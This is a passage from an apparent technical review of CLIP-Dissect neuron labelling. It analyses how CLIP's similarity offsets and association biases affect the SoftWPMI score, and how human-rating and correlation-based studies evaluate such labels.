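Suppose CLIP adds a constant $b$ to one word's similarity on every image. With hard WPMI and $n$ top-activating images per neuron, the word's probability on each image grows by a factor of $e^{ab}$. (The word also appears in the denominator $Z_i$, but as one term in a thousand or more, so the change there is negligible.) The two terms of the score and the score itself become

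$$\begin{aligned}
\log p'(t_m \mid B_k) &= \log p(t_m \mid B_k) + anb \\
\log p'(t_m) &= \log p(t_m) + anb \\
\text{wpmi}'(t_m, q_k) &= \text{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) + (1 - \lambda)\, anb
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because every neuron's contribution to the average contains the same factor $e^{anb}$, which can be taken outside the sum. At $\lambda = 1$ the offset vanishes almost completely. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the value Oikarinen and Weng used for hard WPMI, 40% of it remains. With their other settings, $a = 2$ and $n = 28$, an offset of 0.05 still adds 1.12 to the word's score for every neuron. A real advantage of 0.02 on one neuron's pictures alone would add the same amount to that neuron's score, so the word can outscore another word that fits the neuron slightly better.

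Oikarinen and Weng chose 0.6 by tuning on output neurons. If large offsets had been spoiling many labels there, a value closer to 1 would probably have worked better. The choice of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that the offsets were small, or that a stronger subtraction did more harm than good.

It can make labels worse because it also penalises words that correctly describe many neurons, such as "dog" when the list lacks "husky".

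### Why soft weights cancel less cleanly

In SoftWPMI, each image contributes the factor $(1 - w_i) + w_i\, p(t_m \mid x_i)$. An offset multiplies the probability by $e^{ab}$ but does not change the constant $1 - w_i$, so the factor grows proportionally less than the probability does. It grows more when the word fits the image better. The offset therefore adds more to the word's fit with neurons it already suits, and subtracting the average no longer cancels this effect exactly.

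An offset alone never makes a word a neuron's label, because a word with the same similarity to every image scores zero with or without one. For words that show some difference between neurons, however, an offset magnifies that difference. In the earlier example with a layer of 512 neurons, a word that fitted only one of them scored about 0.8 with a list of 20,000 words. An offset of 0.05 raises this to about 1.3, so an overrated word can outscore an accurately rated word that should score up to 1.6 times as high. With 1,000 words, the score is already close to its limit of 6.2, so an offset can barely raise it. Overrated words are therefore more of a problem with longer lists.

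The subtraction also helps with confusion between similar names, provided that the layer contains the right neurons. Suppose CLIP slightly prefers "husky" to "malamute" even on pictures of malamutes:

| Word | Similarity to husky pictures | Similarity to malamute pictures | Similarity to other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| "malamute" | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A classifier based on CLIP would call every malamute a husky, but SoftWPMI can still label the malamute neuron correctly. In a layer of 1,000 output neurons, with the 1,000 class names as the word list, "malamute" scores 6.9 for that neuron and "husky" scores 2.5. SoftWPMI lowers a word's score according to its average fit across the layer, and "husky" fits the husky neuron much better than it fits the malamute neuron. If the husky neuron is removed from the layer, both words score about 6.9 for the malamute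 neuron, with "husky" ahead by 0.002.

An output layer has a neuron for every class, so it offers this protection almost everywhere, but a hidden layer may have one neuron for sled dogs and none for the neighbouring breed. High accuracy on the class-name test may therefore overstate how well the score corrects CLIP's confusions in hidden layers.

### Why plain cosine has no such protection

Plain cosine compares a word's whole column of $P$ with the neuron's activations and subtracts nothing, so an offset stays in the column. Its effect is the reverse of what one might expect. For a neuron whose activations have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the score is

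$$\cos = \frac{1 + \rho t}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + t^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the column and the activations, and $t$ is the column's standard deviation divided by its mean. Suppose two words both have a mean similarity of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The better one has a correlation of 0.50 with the neuron and scores 0.739, and the other has 0.45 and scores 0.735. Now add 0.05 to every entry in the better word's column. The correlation doesn't change, but the column becomes flatter relative to its mean, the score drops to 0.733, and the worse word wins.

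So plain cosine gives too low a score to a well-fitting word that CLIP overrates, and too high a score to one that CLIP underrates. Two other scores avoid this problem. The cubed cosine from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* first subtracts the column's mean, which removes any offset exactly. Rank reorder uses only the order of the images in the column, which stays the same when a constant is added to every entry.

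### What the subtraction cannot repair

**Poor knowledge of rare words** leaves CLIP's scores for a rare word too similar between images that match it and images that don't, and subtracting a constant can't restore the missing difference. Users can reduce the problem by drawing the word list from captions. Bhalla and colleagues built their vocabulary from the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, which most CLIP variants had many chances to learn. However, a list built this way leaves out rare names, even when one would be the correct label.

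**Partial hubs** also survive the correction. These are words that are too close to one region of the image space, such as photographs of wildlife, but normal elsewhere. "Juvenile", which CLIP-Dissect gave to neurons for sea lions, ptarmigans and coots, could be one. The average over the layer fully penalizes such a word only if many of the layer's neurons respond to the same region.

**The prompt template** changes the word vectors. Allingham and colleagues report that one CLIP model classified 64.18% of ImageNet pictures correctly from bare class names, 66.92% with "A photo of ..." and 68.57% with the average of 80 templates. CLIP-Dissect's released code uses bare words, the weakest of the three. Anything a template adds equally to all words cancels out in the softmax, in both classification and labelling, so the single template's 2.7-point gain must come from changes that differ between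 words. Some of these changes shift a word's score by the same amount for every picture, and SoftWPMI would mostly remove them anyway. The rest improve the match between particular words and pictures, which could improve labels too.

A template suits some words better than others. "A photo of a bus" is a normal caption, but "a photo of a graduating" is not, and a list of common English words contains many words like "graduating". Averaging over varied templates would reduce the problem and add almost no computation, since the program computes each word's vector only once.

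Anyone with the matrix $P$ can test most of these predictions in a few minutes by subtracting each column's mean, labelling the layer again, and counting the labels that change. If the algebra describes real layers well, few labels should change under SoftWPMI with a short list, more with 20,000 words, and many under plain cosine. The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of the template's wording, but a second run with a different template would show how much of the labelling depends on it.

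## Labels that name what CLIP associates with the images

SoftWPMI's subtraction removes most of the error when CLIP overrates a word on every picture, but it fails when CLIP overrates the word only on pictures of a certain kind. For instance, CLIP might give "zebra" a high similarity to striped shirts because captions that mention zebras usually come with striped pictures. This is an association bias, where CLIP raises a word's similarity to a kind of image that doesn't show what the word names. A neuron that responds to such images can then get a label for something it doesn't detect.

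### Why the subtraction leaves the bias in place

Suppose CLIP adds an error $b$ to a word's similarity on striped images only. A share $\pi$ of the layer's neurons have nothing but striped images among their $n$ top-activating images, and the other neurons have none. Apart from the error, the word fits all the neurons equally well. With hard WPMI and $\lambda = 1$, the word's score for a neuron with striped images is then (the derivation is the writer's own)

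$$anb - \log\left(1 - \pi + \pi e^{anb}\right)$$

The first term is what the error adds to the word's fit with this neuron, and the second is what it adds to the average over the layer. With $a = 2$, $n = 28$ and an error of 0.05, the first term is 2.8.

| Share of neurons with striped images | Score the word gains from the error | Part of the error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.63 | 23% |
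| 10% | 1.87 | 67% |
| 1% | 2.66 | 95% |

An error that affects every neuron cancels completely, but one that affects a few neurons survives almost untouched.

Correct words get their scores the same way. If the similarity for "stripes" is 0.05 higher on striped images because CLIP recognises the stripes, the word also scores 2.66 in a layer where 1% of the neurons respond to stripes. The matrix $P$ contains the similarities but not the reasons for them, so a stronger subtraction would remove correct matches along with false ones.

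The subtraction can even favour the association. Suppose ten neurons in a layer respond to blue, and the top images of one of them happen to be underwater photographs. Because "blue" fits all ten neurons and "underwater" fits only one, the highest possible score for "underwater" is $\log 10$, or 2.3, above that for "blue".

### Blue, stripes and white backgrounds

Early layers are a good place to look for such errors, because many neurons there respond to colours and textures, while most nouns on the word list name other things. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label early neurons that people had already described in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It produced some good labels, naming the right colour for four neurons and recognising that another responds to text in the picture, which MILAN missed.

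Three neurons in the first layer got wrong labels. Neuron 16 was labelled "underwater" but probably responds to something closer to blue, and neuron 28 was labelled "zebra" but probably responds to stripes. Neuron 24 is active on white backgrounds, and its label doesn't describe this at all. These interpretations are Oikarinen and Weng's judgements, and they don't report testing them with new pictures.

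The "underwater" label is weak evidence of a bias in CLIP, because the human annotators made the same mistake. The neuron's top-activating images probably show underwater scenes, in which case CLIP described them correctly. The error then comes from the probing images. If the bluest ones were all taken underwater, neither a person nor a program can tell from them whether "blue" or "underwater" activates the neuron.

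The label "zebra" could be wrong for either of two reasons. If the neuron's top images show zebras, CLIP has identified the images correctly, but the label misdescribes what the neuron responds to. If they show striped shirts and fences, CLIP has an association bias. Pictures of plain stripes can test for both problems. If they activate the neuron strongly, "zebra" is too narrow a label. If CLIP also gives them an unusually high score for "zebra", it has the bias.

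CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron with a word that CLIP associates with the images even when a more accurate word is on its list. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, it labelled one neuron "zebra" even though "stripes" was also on the list, as it used that label for another neuron. It labelled four more neurons in that layer "snorkeling". One version of MILAN described two of these as responding to blue objects or to green and blue objects, which is probably closer to the truth. Another version called one of them "underwater".

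Images with somewhat lower activations can also help readers judge a label. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of several neurons' activations. Colour labels tended to fit all three groups, while object and scene labels often fitted only the top 0.1%. A neuron for blue should therefore have skies and blue cars among the images that activate it less strongly, but SoftWPMI uses only the top 100 images.

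### Where in the picture the neuron is active

CLIP-Dissect reduces a neuron's activation map to its average, which discards the position of the activity. A neuron with activation 8 on 5% of the picture and zero elsewhere gets the same value as one with activation 0.4 everywhere. CLIP compares each word with the whole picture, including the parts that don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng call ignoring position the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work, and say it makes low-level concepts harder to detect.

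Averaging also affects which images rank highest. If a neuron's activation is 1 wherever the picture is blue and 0 elsewhere (the writer's own example), a photograph that is 95% blue gets 0.95, and one in which a blue car fills a fifth of the frame gets 0.20. The top images will be almost entirely blue, as underwater photographs often are. This could explain the four "snorkeling" neurons.

Averaging can't explain the errors in the ResNet-152, because there Oikarinen and Weng used the highest value in each map instead of the average, to match how the human annotators' images had been chosen. The maximum doesn't favour large blue areas, but like the average, it discards position.

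Position matters because CLIP's vector for a picture mixes everything in it. If a picture shows a teapot on a white background, words for the teapot will match it well even when the teapot doesn't activate the neuron for white backgrounds. Bhalla and colleagues tested this mixing by placing two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank one. They then approximated CLIP's vector for the combination with a weighted sum of the vectors for the two pictures. The best weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.45 on average, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the actual vector.

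Network Dissection compares the active region with the annotators' masks, so it can distinguish the teapot from the background. Broden includes colours, so "white" is a possible label. FALCON and SAND keep CLIP but crop or mask each picture first, so that CLIP scores mainly the active region. This should help with small objects but may help less with plain backgrounds, because a patch of white gives CLIP little to match.

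A ResNet averages each map in its last hidden layer before classifying the picture, so averaging the map there loses nothing that the network uses. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* concentrates on this layer partly for that reason. Its descriptions predict activations much less well in the first block of the ResNet-50 than in the last, with mean correlations of 0.23 and 0.38. For CLIP-Dissect's labels, the correlations are 0.07 and 0.19. The paper says this is likely because the early neurons are harder to describe and the model that predicts the activations can't take position into account.

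### Correct labels from unrelated pictures

CLIP's associations can also produce correct labels. In the CIFAR-100 test, CLIP-Dissect named many dog breeds and bird species, even though the images included no dogs or birds. Oikarinen and Weng don't say which word list they used for this test, but it must have included the class names, because CLIP-Dissect produced the label "little blue heron", which isn't in the default list of single words.

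If the labels come from the same run as the overall accuracy of 46.2%, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 38% of the dog and bird neurons and 48% of the others (the writer's calculation). The lack of suitable pictures therefore reduced accuracy surprisingly little.

CLIP-Dissect can label a neuron with a concept that appears in none of the probing images, which Oikarinen and Weng count as a strength. Network Dissection cannot do this, because such a concept has empty masks and therefore an intersection over union of zero. A method that captions the top images is also unlikely to find these labels, since people would not describe a picture of a dolphin as a heron. CLIP-Dissect can therefore be useful when the user has no pictures of the things a network was trained to recognise.

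But the same ability means that a label can name something no probing image contains. A stripe neuron could get the label "zebra" in the same way that the heron neuron got "little blue heron". The heron label is correct because training tied that neuron to herons. Both the classifier and CLIP probably learned to respond to features that go with herons, such as long necks or water, and CIFAR-100 has pictures with some of those features. A hidden neuron that responds only to long necks could have much the same profile as the heron neuron.

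Readers can check an output neuron's label against its class name, but a hidden neuron has no class name. A reader who saw a hidden neuron labeled "little blue heron" above a row of dolphins would probably reject the label, even if it were right. Accepting every such label would also mean accepting the wrong names that CLIP-Dissect gave to 109 of the 177 dog and bird neurons.

The word list also made the test easier than ordinary labelling. A list of class names has few words for features such as "neck" or "wet", so a match based on those features still had to produce a class name. A list of 20,000 common words includes such features as well as animals, so either could become the label. When a label names something absent from the top images, the user can test the label by collecting pictures of that thing and checking whether they activate the neuron.

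### Objects before attributes

A neuron may get the label "zebra" rather than "stripes" partly because CLIP represents images mainly through objects. Bhalla and colleagues broke CLIP's image vectors down into weighted sums of a few words each and sorted the words by part of speech. Nouns were by far the most common in every dataset they examined, and adjectives and verbs also had smaller weights. The researchers suggest that a noun often already carries the information in other words, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit".

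The result also reflects the vocabulary and the method. The vocabulary came from captions, which probably contain more nouns than adjectives, and the method favours descriptions with few words, so it will tend to produce "lemon" rather than a combination of "yellow" and "fruit". CLIP-Dissect can return only one word, which may similarly bias it towards nouns.

Some of the descriptions also include things that CLIP associates with the images but that the images don't show. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the main words were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Together they describe a black retriever with a curly coat well, but the pictures don't show poodles. If CLIP-Dissect labeled a neuron with only one of the three, "poodle" would be misleading.

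Photographs of kimonos produced "doll" as the seventh most common word, although they all show real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. Photographs of monarch butterflies produced "lilac flowers", but that link comes from the images in the dataset, nearly half of which contain purple flowers.

CLIP may also link concepts because of how it stores them. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that CLIP's own neurons each respond to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars.

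### Colours that belong to another object

CLIP can match a colour word to an object instead of to the colour itself. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures that each show two different fruits or vegetables side by side. They had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with one of five colours. CLIP was almost always right when the picture showed a single object, but with two objects it chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

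They attribute this to CLIP treating both the picture and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. "Lemon" already covers the lemon and its yellow colour. Adding "purple" covers part of the eggplant, which the sentence doesn't otherwise mention, so the sentence matches the whole picture better with "purple" than with "yellow".

This depends on a strong link between the object and its usual colour. When Yamada and colleagues used pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, CLIP chose the two objects' colours about equally often. It still named the colour of a single object correctly in about 80% of cases, so it can recognise colours without relying on the object's usual colour. The bias also appears with ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to colour questions about such photographs and attributed roughly half to the bias.

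For neuron labels, the effect matters most when the list contains phrases. Suppose a neuron responds to lemons, and many of its top images also contain eggplants. "Purple lemon" can then score higher than "yellow lemon", because "purple" matches the eggplants and "lemon" matches the lemons. Adding phrases to a list can make labels more precise, but it also favors phrases that combine unrelated parts of a scene.

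A negative phrase is unlikely to solve the problem. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary and found that the average cosine similarity between a word and its negation was 0.87, or 0.61 after they subtracted the average word vector. An entry such as "blue, not underwater" might therefore match underwater scenes about as well as "underwater" does.

### Word order, and what belongs to what

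*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger test, in which CLIP connected attributes with objects only weakly. For each picture, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 cases, where guessing would give 50%. In a similar test with captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it chose correctly 61% of the time for verbs and 56% for spatial relations.

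Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that CLIP can do well in training without learning word order. The training task is to match pictures with their captions, and knowing which words a caption contains is usually enough. When the researchers shuffled the words in captions from two standard collections, most of the models they tested found the right matches nearly as often as before.

More recent work traces the problem to how CLIP compares pictures with text. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) repeated the swapped-caption test on three sets of artificial scenes, and CLIP was right in 50% to 56% of cases. They then trained simple classifiers to find the attribute of a given object from CLIP's vector for the picture alone, and these were right for 95% to 99% of new scenes. Classifiers trained on the caption vectors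 were right in 99% to 100% of cases.

Part of this success needs no link between attributes and objects. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present without connecting them to objects. Classifiers using these encoders' vectors still reached 66% for pictures and 85% for text, both well below the results with CLIP's vectors. CLIP's vectors therefore seem to record which attribute belongs to which object, but the similarities between pictures and captions, which make up all of CLIP-Dissect's matrix $P$, hardly reflect it.

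Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by multiplying every text vector by a matrix $A$, which they had trained on captions with swapped attributes. CLIP-Dissect could use the same correction by calculating

$$P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot (A\,T_m)$$

The correction would take almost no extra time and wouldn't require retraining CLIP. It has been tested on captions, not on neuron labels. It may do little for a list of single words, which have no attributes to connect with objects, but it could help with phrases such as "red bird in a green tree".

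### Words written in the picture

CLIP also responds to writing in images. Bhalla and colleagues show a photograph for which the description of CLIP's vector includes the text on a sign. They conclude that CLIP gives text priority over objects, but a single picture is weak evidence for this. Their description of photographs of face powder includes "benefit", the name of a cosmetics brand visible in the pictures. CLIP may have matched the writing on the packaging, or it may have learned what the brand's products look like. In either case, "benefit" would be a confusing label for a neuron that responds to make-up.

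Text in images should affect a label mainly when the same words appear in many of a neuron's top images. By this report's own calculation, with the hard WPMI settings, text that raises a word's similarity by 0.20 in one image adds 0.4 to the word's fit, while a brand name or watermark that raises it by only 0.05 in all 28 images adds 2.8. Street signs with different texts should therefore do little harm, but logos and watermarks are worth checking for.

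### Exchanging CLIP for SigLIP

Since the associations come from the model that matches words to pictures, a different model might give better labels. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, descriptions built with SigLIP scored 0.3772, while those built with CLIP ViT-L/14-336 scored 0.3243.

A second SigLIP model scored the descriptions in both cases, which may have favoured SigLIP's descriptions. If both SigLIP models associate "zebra" with stripes, a description that contains "zebra" will correctly predict the activations of a stripe neuron and get a high score. The paper warns that a scoring model can share the misunderstandings of the model that wrote the description. It therefore used two different models, but models from the same family may still share many associations.

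The paper also repeated the scoring with CLIP ViT-L/14-336 in place of the second SigLIP model:

| Source of the descriptions | Scored by SigLIP | Scored by CLIP | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, built with SigLIP | 0.3772 | 0.2961 | 22% |
| Linear Explanations, built from annotations | 0.2924 | 0.2545 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.1871 | 0.1725 | 8% |
| Network Dissection | 0.1242 | 0.1003 | 19% |
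| MILAN | 0.0920 | 0.0789 | 14% |

All the scores fell, probably because CLIP is a weaker scoring model. SigLIP's descriptions lost the most, and their lead over the annotation-based descriptions shrank from 0.085 to 0.042. The paper concludes that the related scoring model had helped them. CLIP-Dissect lost the least, perhaps because a CLIP model had chosen its labels. The size of the advantage is hard to determine, though, because Network Dissection, which uses neither model, still lost 19%.

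SigLIP's descriptions scored best under both scoring models, so SigLIP is probably better for this purpose. But its descriptions scored only 0.053 higher than CLIP's, which is not much more than the 0.043 by which SigLIP's lead shrank when the scoring model changed. A fairer comparison would also score CLIP's descriptions with CLIP, or score both sets with a model from a third family.

Switching to a model trained differently may reduce association bias more. Yamada and colleagues compared several models on the fruit and vegetable pictures. The bias was strong in models trained like CLIP to compare separate vectors for pictures and text, and weaker in the part of BLIP that processes the picture and text together. OFA, which learned only by generating its output piece by piece, showed little or none. But a model that generates text can still show this bias. BLIP's captioning part, which shares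 its training with a CLIP-like part, gave the other object's colour 47% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among five colours.

A model that processes images and words together is too slow to label a whole network from scratch. With 50,000 images and 20,000 words, it would have to process a billion pairs, whereas CLIP needs to compute only 70,000 vectors. A user could instead let CLIP-Dissect propose the five best words for a neuron, then use the slower model to check only those words against the neuron's top 100 images, which takes 500 pairs per neuron.

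## Human raters and neurons that no single word fits

The class-name test doesn't work for hidden neurons, so the usual check is to show people the label next to the neuron's top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng ran two such studies on the same five layers of two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

### Ratings of the top ten images

The first study used 50 random neurons from each layer, 500 in all. Two evaluators looked at each neuron's ten top-activating images and judged whether the label matched them. "Yes" scored 1 and meant that most of the images fitted the label. "Maybe" scored 0.5 and meant that three to six of them did, or that the label was roughly right but too general or slightly off. "No" scored 0 and meant that most of the images fitted badly.

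The average score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng suggest reading it as the percentage of neurons that the method describes well, but that is generous, because a "maybe" earns half a point. The share of "yes" answers could be anywhere from 31%, if all the other answers were "maybe", to 65.5%, if none were. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. One said "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%, so most of their disagreements were between "maybe" and either "yes" or "no".

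The second study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It covered 200 random neurons per layer, or every neuron in layers with fewer than 200. Three raters per neuron saw its ten top images and rated their agreement with the label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.57.

| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) |
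|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Second | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Third | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Fourth | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Fifth | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

In both studies, the labels fitted best in the first layer and worst in one of the middle layers. Each figure from the two evaluators is based on 50 neurons, so its standard error could be as high as 0.07. The drop to 0.410 in the ResNet-18 is too large to be explained by sampling error, but sampling error could explain the order of the ResNet-50's middle layers. Oikarinen and Weng think early neurons respond to clear, simple things and late neurons to clear, complex ones, while neurons in the middle layers are harder to describe. They add that some of the randomly chosen neurons may have no simple description.

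The first layer may also do well because raters can easily accept a wrong label there. If a neuron detects blue but the rater sees only underwater photographs, even a careful rater will accept "underwater" as its label.

### Random words scored 2.61

To check the raters, Oikarinen and Weng labeled ten neurons per layer with words drawn at random from the list. These words received an average rating of 2.61. A random word should fit almost none of the images, so careful raters should have rated it close to 1. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the average is higher than they expected and attribute it to noise in the ratings.

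Careless clicking can't fully explain the random words' average rating of 2.61 (the calculation is the writer's own). Suppose some answers were guesses, spread evenly over the five options, and all the others gave a random word 1. About 80% of the answers would have to be guesses to produce that average. But then even perfect labels would average only 3.4, and the real labels averaged 3.57. So the raters must also have leaned towards agreeing, or found some connection between random words and the pictures.

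A rating of 3.57 out of 5 therefore means little without the score for random words. The labels scored 0.96 higher than random words, which is 40% of the way from the random words' score to a perfect 5. Labels beat random words by 0.72 in the worst layer and by 1.29 in the best. The study with two evaluators didn't include random words, so its score of 0.655 can't be compared with that of a useless method, though its evaluators may have been stricter than the crowd.

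### What the top images leave out

Even perfect raters would see only ten of the tens of thousands of probing images, so Oikarinen and Weng also sampled images from further down the ranking, where labels other than colours often no longer fit.

Part of this decline is unavoidable. The ImageNet validation set has 50 pictures of each class, which is 0.1% of the total. Even if a neuron detected one class perfectly, only 50 of the 500 images in its top 1% could show that class. The label is complete if the neuron is almost inactive on the other 450, but it covers only part of what the neuron does if the activation is still half as high as on the best image. A ranking by percentage doesn't distinguish the two cases.

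*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) states the objection more formally. It treats a label as a prediction that the neuron is active on images that show the concept. The label's recall is then the share of highly activating images that show the concept, and the usual rating study measures only recall. (Yan and colleagues call this share precision, because they treat the neuron as the predictor and the concept as the truth.) Images that show the concept but leave the neuron inactive don't affect recall.

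For this reason, a label that is far too broad can get a perfect score. As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 of 50,000 images show animals, 50 of those show dalmatians, and a neuron is active only on the dalmatians. "Animal" fits all ten of the neuron's top images as well as "dalmatian" does, even though the neuron is inactive on the other 19,950 animal images. Across all 50,000 images, the correlation between activation and the presence of the concept is 1 for "dalmatian" and 0.04 for "animal".

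### Rating the whole range of activations

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a crowdsourced study built on that correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ indicates whether the image shows the concept, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. Raters see a label and 15 images, and select the images that contain what the label describes, without judging the neuron itself. In an earlier version of the study, raters were instructed to look up unfamiliar words, such as "ground beetle", with an image search. A random word should have a correlation of about zero, so this measure has a natural zero, unlike the five-point scale.

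Having three people label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for a single word would cost about $600. A small random sample would not work for rare concepts, since 180 random images would contain on average only 0.18 pictures of a concept that appears in 50 of the 50,000. The researchers therefore used SigLIP to estimate which images show the concept. They sampled images more often when the estimate and the neuron's activation together contributed a lot to the correlation, then weighted each image to correct for its chance of being chosen. A fifth of the sampling did not use SigLIP, so that images with wrong estimates could be chosen too.

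They also corrected for errors by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. Suppose an image has a 5% chance of showing the concept before anyone rates it. Under Bayes' rule, that chance rises to only 66% if all three raters say the concept is present, and to 15% if two of the three do (the writer's calculation from the published settings). A majority vote would treat both results as a certain yes. A second version of the correction replaces the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

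The study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. It compared the five labelling methods that had scored best out of eight on an automatic test. Two were CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. The others were Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron; INVERT, which chooses among annotated class names; and MAIA, a language model that runs its own experiments by viewing, generating and editing images. Three raters assessed each of 180 images per label, at a total cost of $2,160 for 1,000 labels.

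| Method | ResNet-50, raters only | Transformer, raters only | Average over both networks and three ways of combining ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.087 |

CLIP-Dissect came second overall, but its place is less secure than it looks from the averages, because it depends mainly on the transformer results, where the standard errors were about 0.014. On the ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect was level with INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, and INVERT overtook it when SigLIP's guesses were included. The earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), used two raters and 90 images per label. It ranked the same two methods highest, with CLIP-Dissect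 further ahead of the rest.

Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is also uncertain. With the raters' answers alone, *Beyond Top Activations* gives p-values of 0.06 on the ResNet-50 and 0.43 on the transformer, so neither difference is statistically significant. Both become significant once SigLIP's guesses are included, and the lead on the transformer grows from 0.008 to 0.088. But SigLIP also chose the words for Linear Explanations, so including its guesses may have favoured that method here, as in the automatic scoring. Using a newer SigLIP model for the guesses gave much the same result.

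There is still good reason to expect Linear Explanations to win, because it fits the whole range of activations. CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images, and the two methods based on language models rely mainly on the most activating ones, which can make their descriptions too specific. CLIP-Dissect is the fastest, labelling the ResNet-50 layer in about 5 minutes, compared with about an hour for Linear Explanations, 55 hours for Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours for MAIA.

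### How bad is a correlation of 0.1?

All the scores are low, around 0.2 at best, and the researchers take this as a sign that labelling methods or the networks themselves need to improve. That is probably right, but rare concepts make the numbers look worse than they are. If a share $p$ of the images shows the concept, the correlation equals (a standard identity)

$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_a}$$

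where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the neuron's average activations on images with and without the concept. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, a correlation of 0.1 means that those images activate the neuron 3.2 standard deviations more than the others do. Most people would call that a good label. For a concept in a tenth of the images, the same correlation means a difference of only a third of a standard deviation.

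So when responses are equally strong, the measure gives broad words higher scores. SoftWPMI tends to favour narrower words because it penalises words that fit many neurons. This could explain some of the gap between CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Noise in the ratings adds to the uncertainty. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels. In the trial with known answers, it was 0.40 for the crowd and 0.77 for three of the researchers, who rated a sample of the same material. Better raters would evidently help, although some of the disagreement came from labels nobody could apply, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity". The researchers also warn that raters without special knowledge may favour simple descriptions, and that methods based on Broden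 might do better in lower layers. The study provides no evidence about the middle layers, where the earlier ratings of CLIP-Dissect were lowest.

### A label for every neuron

MAIA has a way to indicate that it couldn't label a neuron, but CLIP-Dissect always returns the highest-scoring word, even when all 20,000 fit badly. It labelled one neuron in the first layer of the ResNet-152 "music". Oikarinen and Weng think this label is wrong, but neither the human annotators nor MILAN could describe the neuron clearly either. In a table of results, only the score would suggest that "music" might not be a correct label.

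Oikarinen and Weng proposed a cut-off of 0.16 on the SoftWPMI score. They chose the lowest value for which the neurons above it had an average rating of at least 0.75 from their two evaluators. The neurons at or below it averaged 0.53. By this standard, 69.7% of the neurons in the ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ResNet-50 are interpretable, and they conclude that the remaining 20% to 30% have no simple explanation.

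The share must have been lower among the 500 rated neurons. Their average was 0.655 overall, 0.75 above the cut-off and 0.53 below it, which implies that about 58% of them passed (the writer's calculation). The share was probably lower because the rated sample took 50 neurons from every layer, while the last layer of the ResNet-50 contains more than half of the neurons in the five layers.

The cut-off separates good labels from bad ones only roughly. Labels below it averaged 0.53, which is a "maybe", so many of the rejected labels were at least half right. Labels above it averaged 0.75, so many of those could still be bad. The target of 0.75 is also a choice, and the same ratings were used to set the cut-off and to judge it. Calling a neuron "uninterpretable" is wrong if its score is low only because the right word is missing from the list or CLIP can't match it.

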